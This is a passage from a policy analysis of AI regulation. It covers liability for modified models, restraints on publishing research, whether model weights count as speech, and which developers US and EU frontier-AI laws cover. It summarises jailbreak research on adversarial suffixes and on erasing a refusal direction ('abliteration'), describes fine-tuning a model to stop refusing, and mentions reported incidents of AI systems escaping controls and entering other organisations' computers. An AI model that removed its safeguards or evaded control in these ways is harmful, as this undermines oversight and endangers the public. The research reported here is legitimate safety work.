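If prevention fails, victims can sue to recover their losses. Suppose a company publishes an image generator, a hobbyist removes its filter, and a stranger uses the new version to make abuse images. The stranger may be anonymous or have no money. The hobbyist deliberately made the abuse easier, but the company can argue that it did not cause the harm because it did not control what the other two did. In a negligence case, the victim would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The company's position would be weaker if it knew that people could remove the filter in a few minutes.

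The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it takes on the maker's liability. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model would therefore probably not be liable under it, but a small firm that sold the same model would be. A company that supplies software to clinics could also be liable if it built a faulty open model into its product. It is less certain whether an open-weight model counts as open-source software if its licence restricts its use.

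Warner's bill on image generators would treat a person who materially modifies and distributes a model as its developer. People could sue a developer whose weak controls had allowed someone to use their likeness in child abuse images. They could claim their actual losses plus the developer's profits from the violation, or a fixed $50,000, whether the developer was a student or a multinational company. The bill does not define "sufficiently robust" controls. Its only direct ban on private developers concerns circumvention tools, so it is also unclear what rule a developer with weak controls would have broken.

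Liability encourages people to take care only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that it works poorly when they could not afford the damages or might never face a claim. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to that amount. But if the developer owns $100,000 and victims would manage to identify and sue them only one time in five, the developer's expected payment is:

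0.01 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $200

A developer who thinks only about money would then spend no more than $200 on the precaution. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference for small firms, because the insurer would pay claims the firms could not. But anonymous uploaders would not buy it, and insurers would struggle to price thousands of unusual releases.

Another objection to relying on liability is that damages cannot undo deaths, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to award them. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers would pay for some of the risk in advance. This could change how a company with billions of dollars behaves, but it would have little effect on an individual whom ordinary damages would already bankrupt or who did not expect to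 be found.

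## Rules on research and publication

A dangerous method can spread before anyone sells a product based on it. Once a paper explains how to train a model more cheaply or remove its refusals, thousands of people can repeat the work, including people who would never be sued. Researchers have sometimes withheld such results. Some lawmakers and campaigners now want to ban certain kinds of AI research.

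### Holding back results by choice

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Others could copy GPT-2 without OpenAI's permission. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates published a full-size copy that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution therefore gave people about six months to prepare for a public model of that size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also announced a copy but decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others. A year later he helped found EleutherAI, which went on to publish larger models.

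In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that their software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. The software normally penalised any molecule that it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the team reversed this setting to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. The team published an account of the experiment but withheld details that would have helped someone repeat it.

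The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted, and an attacker would still have to manufacture them. But the team used public data and open-source software, and other chemists could do the same. Withholding the details kept the list of candidates from potential attackers, but the researchers could not warn people about the idea without describing it.

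### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases it. The effect depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

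Disclosure works well for flaws in ordinary software because developers can often fix them quickly. The OpenClaw project, for example, could write a fix for its malicious-link flaw soon after researchers found it. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish some weeks or months later, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn the details. No similar fix can protect people from new nerve agents, so publishing a list of them would help attackers far more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers should not simply adopt the habits of computer security, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which change slowly.

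Secrecy works best when few people could make the discovery themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. In 1940 only a few laboratories could do this work, and many of the physicists knew each other. By contrast, two graduates were able to replicate GPT-2 with borrowed computing power.

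### What existing review covers

Ethics boards at American universities approve research on human subjects. A student who fine-tunes a model on public text usually has no human subjects, so the board never sees the project. When a board does review a study, federal rules tell it not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks. A board could therefore check that volunteers in a persuasion experiment had consented, but the rules do not ask it to consider who might use the persuasive model afterwards.

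In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader effects of their work, including harmful uses. Its reviewers can also refer a paper for ethical review. By the time a paper is reviewed, its authors have finished the research and have often posted the paper and code online, so a rejection denies them prestige but doesn't make the work unavailable. Some grant programmes at Stanford University make applicants explain possible harms to society before they receive any money. This is early enough to change a project, but the requirement only affects people who apply for those grants.

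The life sciences have stricter rules. A 2024 US policy required federally funded institutions to review certain experiments on dangerous organisms and toxins before they began. It encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could help someone design such agents. In May 2025, the executive order that told officials to replace the DNA-screening policy also gave them 120 days to replace this one. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

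Even if fully in force, the 2024 policy would have covered only a small part of AI research. A laboratory that used a model to plan an experiment with a listed virus might have needed approval for the experiment, but a team training a general language model would not have, even if the model could later provide detailed information about viruses. Someone working at home with their own money does not have to undergo any of these reviews.

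### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the law to intervene before anyone builds a dangerous system. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and presented it again on 23 September with a different definition of superintelligence.

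The first definition, in the summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026), covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition in the later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

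The two wordings could lead to different cases. A prosecutor could argue that a current chatbot already matches people across a broad range of tasks, but would find it much harder to prove that it exceeds them in most domains. The phrase about easy modification would leave people who publish weights especially uncertain, because they cannot know what others will be able to add.

The bill would prohibit people from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies would also need permission to develop or distribute other advanced models that met certain technical requirements, and the department would have to approve each model before deployment. Casar says the bill would immediately halt some dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or developing new AI in place of humans.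 Halting AI development by AI comes closest to a limit on research methods. A hobbyist can already ask an agent to adjust a small training program and keep the changes that work, so the law would have to specify how much automation it prohibits.

Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it without good reason. That standard would cover someone who ignored clear signs that an experimental algorithm was becoming superhuman, but not a student who fine-tuned a small model and had no reason to expect anything unusual. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.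 The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, because they regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Sanders's office justified the bill with incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers. All three are large companies, so the incidents are little evidence of how dangerous independent developers are. But if the ban excluded individuals, an employee could resign and continue the same work alone. If Byrnes is right that a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence, a ban that covered only companies would miss the most important cases.

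The bill was still in committee in the autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, although several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

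### MIRI's draft international agreement

MIRI's governance team set out much more detailed limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10²² FLOP and accept monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to put it under international supervision.

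Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on exactly sixteen H100s, four times as many GPUs as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use. At the useful speed assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. Most university groups and hobbyists could therefore keep their equipment without supervision. Projects the size of BLOOM would need to accept monitoring, and new projects the size of Evo 2 would be illegal.

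Like any compute threshold, this limit would weaken as training methods improved. If the compute required fell tenfold a year, an 18-day run on an unsupervised cluster could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today within two years. If it fell threefold a year, that would take just over four years. The draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer, such as work on more efficient training algorithms, or that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on methods for training across scattered machines. Inspectors could interview researchers, and governments would have to protect people who reported violations.

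MIRI's team wants these limits because it believes a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. It argues that governments should halt progress until they have good reason to think it can continue safely. The team admits the political will for such an agreement does not exist. People who think catastrophe is unlikely, or that developers will find problems while systems are still weak enough to correct, have much less reason to accept the limits.

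The research ban would affect small developers more than the hardware limit. Developers with only a few GPUs study how to train models with less data and cheaper hardware because they cannot afford more computing power. Prime Intellect's methods for training over the internet would probably be illegal, and papers on low-cost fine-tuning, such as *s1*, might be too. The ban is a logical addition to the limit on computing power, but it requires governments to police research as well as hardware.

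### Source code as speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The best-known precedent began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for the program and for the academic paper that described it. Bernstein sued and won, first in a district court and then before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

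The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the panel protected source code, the text that programmers write and read, because cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is also protected. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government settled before a new ruling. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

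Later courts agreed that source code can be speech but still allowed some restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. "Code is speech" is therefore a poor summary of the law. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that a padlock also conveys information about how it works, perhaps better than a written description. If conveying information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would protect almost any object or action.

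### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that publishing model weights is generally not protected speech. Programmers discuss source code with one another, but even an expert cannot read billions of weights and understand what they mean. The main purpose of weights is to make a machine do something. He allows two exceptions. A restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and a person might publish weights as a form of protest. He reaches this conclusion despite generally supporting open-source models.

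Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about weights but expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. They compare weights to object code and read *Bernstein* as denying object code protection. Their comparison has less support if, as Rozenshtein says, the appeal judges left that question open. MIRI, on its web page for the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

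The lawyer Paradis (2024) reverses this order of protection in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. In his view, an algorithm is usually a set of instructions, which the government has more freedom to regulate, while a language model's weights are data that represent a large collection of human speech. Developers also use judgement when they choose and balance the training text. Paradis gives the example that a model trained on Fox News transcripts would describe the world very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive, even when software helps.

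Paradis answers the objection that weights are just unreadable numbers by comparing them to a compact disc, whose marks mean nothing until a machine decodes them. The comparison is imperfect because a disc plays back a particular song, while a model can produce endless contradictory statements that nobody chose. Paradis recognises this difference but sees no basis in existing law for treating it as legally relevant. His argument covers only language models. He assumes that models of protein folding or the game of Go get the same protection as scientific data, so his reasoning would offer less support for protecting Evo 2 than for protecting BLOOM.

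Independent developers' work fits these theories unevenly. A developer who carefully selects the texts for fine-tuning a model makes many choices about what it expresses, while one who compresses a model to run on a laptop makes none. In 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A law against removing any trained refusal would cover both that change and retraining a model to explain nerve agents, so it would be difficult to defend as a rule about safety alone.

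Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what models write. Mark and Scher think it probably protects a model's output as the speech of the person using it. Salib, another law professor, argues that an AI's answer is no more the user's speech than a human's answer would be, although rules on tools that people use for speech would still face some constitutional review. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible for a legislature, because the first lawsuit could overturn a law that assumes weights are not speech.

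### Bans, licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban or licence requirement imposed on speech before publication. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication, because the public never gets to judge what the government has suppressed. If a court found that an AI rule affected speech, the legal test it applied would depend on the kind of rule.

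| Kind of rule | What the government would have to show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on a particular publication | Publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage | An order against publishing a training method |
| A law that restricts certain content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) | A ban on models that write instructions for weapons |
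| A law that applies whatever the message | The law is substantially related to an important interest (intermediate scrutiny) | A duty to secure the weights of all very large models |
| A licence before publication | Clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and the burden of proof on the government | Permission to release a model's weights |

If the government classified AI research as secret and tried to stop someone publishing it, it would have to meet the strictest legal test for restricting speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met that test. In 1979 a district court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could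 rule.

Mark and Scher doubt that the *Progressive* decision would help a government restrain AI research on the basis of a predicted catastrophe. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but no AI system had caused comparable destruction when they wrote. Scher's view that classifying research faces serious legal obstacles is unexpected given his policy preferences, since he helped write MIRI's draft agreement. A treaty would not remove the constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

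Mark and Scher think licences for releasing models would have a better chance in court. A judge might see a safety test as a rule about dangerous conduct rather than opinions, and courts have upheld restrictions on software that unlocks DVDs or helps people make untraceable guns. Even under strict scrutiny, a government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching skills such as conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher warn that outright prohibitions come closer to a classic prior restraint, so the Sanders-Casar bill's approval system for advanced models would be easier to defend than its pause or permanent ban.

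Recent American practice has lacked the safeguards listed in the table. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the June order against its models, and the government published no criteria. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the administration's later, unpublished testing framework a de facto licensing system. An individual would depend on published standards and a quick decision much more than a company whose lawyers can negotiate in private, because few people could pay for a lawsuit over a model they were giving away.

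If Mark and Scher are right, the First Amendment would protect a professor's paper on more efficient training more strongly than an upload of trained model weights. This is a problem for MIRI's plan, because the paper could do more than the upload to undermine a limit on computing power. It is less of a problem for a government mainly worried about misuse of existing models, because that misuse usually requires the weights.

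### What open weights give safety research

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the US government that open models are likely to bring many benefits (CDT, 2024). It based this partly on an analogy with open-source software. Research on safeguards gives more direct evidence.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, searched for strings of seemingly random characters that would make a chatbot answer harmful requests. Their program used a model's weights to calculate which changes to the string would make a refusal less likely, which it could not have done through a chat window. They developed the strings on small open-weight models, but many also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google that millions of people used. The strings worked far less often on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told the companies about the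 weakness before publishing.

A year later Andy Arditi and colleagues, who began their project in a training programme for new safety researchers, studied 13 open-weight chat models. In each they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusals. Erasing the pattern made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that current safety training is fragile, which is useful to know before anyone relies on it.

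Hobbyists turned the same discovery into "abliteration", the technique behind the uncensored models on Hugging Face. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help in judging the decision to publish it. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the discovery mainly gave attackers a simpler method. It also showed defenders that they needed stronger safeguards, though these could protect only future models. Publication was probably still worthwhile, because anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how easily people can remove its refusals.

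Companies could keep their weights private but let outside researchers examine them on company computers. But the company would choose who got access and which experiments they could run, and researchers might hesitate to criticise a company that could withdraw their access. Legal protection for outside testers would reduce that problem without giving anyone the weights. Access to the weights would not be enough for a study like *Deep Ignorance*, which needs control of the whole training process.

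### Secrecy, relocation and the restrictors' reply

A research ban could also stop people from sharing results that would help to control AI. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* raises this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI. The essay argues that safety research and research into new capabilities overlap heavily. For example, a discovery about how a model stores facts may help one reader to detect deception and another to train a stronger model.

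Soares accepts the overlap but draws the opposite conclusion. The essay quotes him as supporting research into how models work internally, but not necessarily doing all of it in the open indefinitely. The essay argues that this would hold back safety research, while Soares thinks some discoveries could do more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Both could be right about different results, so a ban on whole fields would be a crude way to separate findings that mostly help safety from those that mostly speed up AI.

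Supporters of a halt can also reply that most of the studies described here used existing models. Researchers could keep studying open-weight models for years, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using current AI systems. If nobody built stronger models, safety researchers would have no new ones to fall behind on, but a country that stopped alone would cut its researchers off from the newest methods while other countries kept using them. The case for restricting safety research along with everything else therefore depends on a halt that covers every country with leading developers.

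Such a halt would be hard to maintain, because people who want to share software have found ways around national rules before. In the 1990s American law restricted exports of the encryption program PGP but not of printed books, so supporters published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Researchers can also move abroad. A rule that kept foreign nationals away from sensitive methods, as the June order did with Anthropic's models, would exclude many doctoral students in American AI laboratories, and some would continue the same work elsewhere.

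Researchers who continue their work in secret lose the outside criticism that might catch a mistake. A company barred from publishing a training method could still use it, so a ban on publication alone would widen the gap between what large developers know and what everyone else can check. MIRI's team would answer that its draft forbids the research itself, and that a secret project would be smaller and slower than an open industry because it could not recruit freely or learn from other groups. The second point is plausible for projects that need thousands of chips, but weaker for the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, which one person might make at home.

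Mark and Scher cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing such a weapon. But a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, as Mark and Scher acknowledge when they distinguish the discovery from the infrastructure needed to use it. The scarcity of these materials was probably more important than the secrecy. *The Progressive* magazine published information about hydrogen bomb design in 1979, and no terrorist group is known to have used it to build one.

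Large AI training runs need advanced chips, which are scarce, so limits on research could support limits on hardware for some time. But a person fine-tuning a downloaded model needs neither secret research nor scarce chips. Withholding a particular list of toxic molecules or the details of an unpatched flaw does little harm to other researchers' work and can deny an attacker something useful. Banning whole areas of AI research does far more harm, and it makes sense only to people who believe that superintelligence is near and very dangerous, and that most major governments would enforce the ban.

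## Which developers the law covers

Most laws that place duties on AI developers apply to very few of them. Legislators can choose which developers to cover based on the developer's legal status, the purpose of the work, whether the model is open, how much money the developer earns or spends, or properties of the model. Each criterion leaves out someone who could do serious harm, so most laws combine two or three.

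### Status, purpose, openness, size and model

A developer's legal status is the easiest criterion to check. The version of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. This exemption left out independent nonprofits that do the same kind of research, such as EleutherAI and the Arc Institute, which built Evo 2 with university scientists. Anyone who bought all the rights to a university's model would have become its developer under that version. Publishing the weights would not have transferred those rights, so anyone could have used a published model without anyone counting as its large developer.

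New York rewrote much of the Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so a university can rely on the exclusion only if the amended text repeats it. Whether it does makes little difference at present, because the Act is aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which cost about $210 million in computing power at $3 per chip-hour.

The EU's AI Act bases its exclusions on purpose instead. It excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions can cover a researcher with no university post. But a developer's purpose can change, and other people may use the model for different purposes. A model file that a doctoral student uploads with a paper is just as useful to a company or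 a criminal as one that a start-up uploads to attract customers. Research can also go wrong before publication. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on advanced models, would require developers to report a loss of control even if the model had never left the company.

EU law partly exempts providers of open-source general-purpose AI models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two requirements do not apply to a provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that interpret this exemption narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial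 use, or if it requires companies with very many users to ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. The exemption does not apply to models classified as a systemic risk.

Europe's exemption rewards developers for letting others check their work, but it also reduces their duties for a release that nobody can undo. The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach, listing the release of weights, new features and new fine-tuning services among the changes to a model that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

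A revenue threshold is easy to check against a company's accounts, and it exempts firms that could not afford lawyers. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), a June 2026 draft of the federal bill covered only companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would not have covered a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, was valued at $32 billion.

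Rules based on the model can apply regardless of who built it. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will meet a compute threshold, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but a small developer may not know what its model can do. This is a problem with Senator Warner's bill on pre-release access.

Both kinds of rule also need to define "model", and the definition can matter more than the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 took about 20 times that much compute, but it generates DNA sequences, so it would probably fall outside the category. The American laws likewise cover only models adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised biological model of any size could therefore be exempt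 from all of these rules.

### What the American laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act's civil penalties apply only to developers above that revenue threshold, so a smaller laboratory that trained a frontier model would not be fined for breaching its duties.

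Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with California's and New York's laws and describes a common framework of risk plans, public reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The June draft of the federal bill closely followed that framework.

Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law but divides developers above it into three tiers. Any developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than its release. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A "large" developer, with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending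 in the previous 36 months, would also need a published risk plan, a yearly independent audit and an entry in a public register. A developer with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts about five companies in the top tier.

Because of the two-part test, the bill only partly closes the Ilya loophole. A laboratory without revenue would now have to report on its models and incidents. But a developer has to exceed both the revenue figure and the spending figure to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest one. Developers must include the revenue and spending of their affiliates, which should prevent a big company from hiding its work in a small subsidiary. However, in what looks like a drafting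 mistake, the bill defines affiliates as organisations linked "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that its parent owned directly might not count.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk addresses small risks that add up. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an earlier open-weight model gives the same one, and new releases would not keep expanding what counts as already available.

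The FRONTIER Act would require officials to consider advances in algorithms and hardware at least every two years, but it would only let them raise its thresholds, which would mean covering fewer developers. The Canary Institute wants Congress to let them lower the compute threshold too. Otherwise, as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to match today's frontier models without taking on any duties under the bill.

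LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees in July, and it has not advanced since. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote it, announced a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a copy of her announcement from Targeted News Service. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* from that time names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The revision would preserve state laws that protect people more strongly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted on 29 November that the new text was still unpublished. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the revision would also add audits for companies whose AI helps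 to build new AI, and that the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes. The tiers and thresholds given here are those of the July bill.

| Law | Developers covered | Exemptions and treatment of modified models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10²³ FLOP; extra duties above 10²⁵ | Excludes models made solely for research. Open-source models have fewer duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider after using more than a third of its original training compute |
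| California SB 53 (in force) | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No exemption for universities or open models. The developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the total |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California since the 2026 amendments | The 2025 text excluded universities doing academic research, and covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million |
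| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, defined largely as in the other two states | Part of the same framework as the other two states |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶; two higher tiers based on both revenue and spending | No exemption for universities or open models. Fine-tuning counts towards the total |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million to train | A fine-tuned version counted as a new model above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million |

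### California's $10 million rule

SB 1047 specified more clearly than its successors who is responsible for a modified model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the result was a "derivative", and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm.

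The compute condition would have been much harder to meet than the $10 million condition people remember. At the speed and the $3 price assumed earlier, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $62 million, so almost everyone who adapted a model could have done so without taking on a developer's duties.

The rule would have made companies that publish weights responsible for changes made by people they could not identify or stop. Critics feared that many of these companies would keep their weights private instead.

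Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but it does not address the smaller models he had mentioned.

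### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers each put a model on Hugging Face, where people in Europe and the United States can download it.

**A person fine-tuning at home** trains Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing requests. This takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. If they cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, about 20,000 times what this person used. The preamble to the AI Act also says that people who develop models for non-professional purposes need not comply with the duties on general-purpose models. Assuming that Alibaba used less than 10²⁶ operations, the two American texts do not apply either. Ordinary criminal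 law still applies, including any offence of making a tool for abuse.

**A university group** trains a language model from scratch with 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $250,000, and publishes it with its code and data. The model is slightly above the Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model. The research exclusion applies while the group is still working on the model, but it is less certain whether it applies after publication. The Act's preamble frees people who develop models for scientific research from a provider's duties, but the exclusion in the Act itself requires research to be the sole purpose, and a licence that lets companies use the model suggests that it isn't. If the group counts as a provider, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because its licence is open-source. In America it has no duties, because it used about a thousandth of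 the compute at which they begin.

A nonprofit that trained an open model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $42 million, would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold or learning that it would meet it. The open-source exemption would not apply, and the nonprofit would owe the full set of duties for systemic-risk models unless it persuaded the Commission that its model poses no such risk. One of those duties, protecting the weights from theft, would mean little once the weights were published. The nonprofit could argue that its model is not on the market, because the AI Act requires commercial supply and it gives the model away. That argument is weak for an organisation that releases models regularly, because the EU's general guidance on product rules accepts that nonprofits can act commercially and exempts only occasional supply by charities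 and hobbyists.

The same nonprofit has no obligations under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act because it is at a fifth of their threshold. If it trained a model five times larger, both would require it to publish a report and disclose incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could then be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, regardless of its income.

A small firm takes an open-weight model that a foreign company trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and spends about $2.1 million on another 10²⁴ FLOP of training to make it better at finding flaws in software. In Europe, the firm would become a provider if it used a third of the original compute, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has used a fiftieth of that amount. It may have other duties if it sells a product built on the model.

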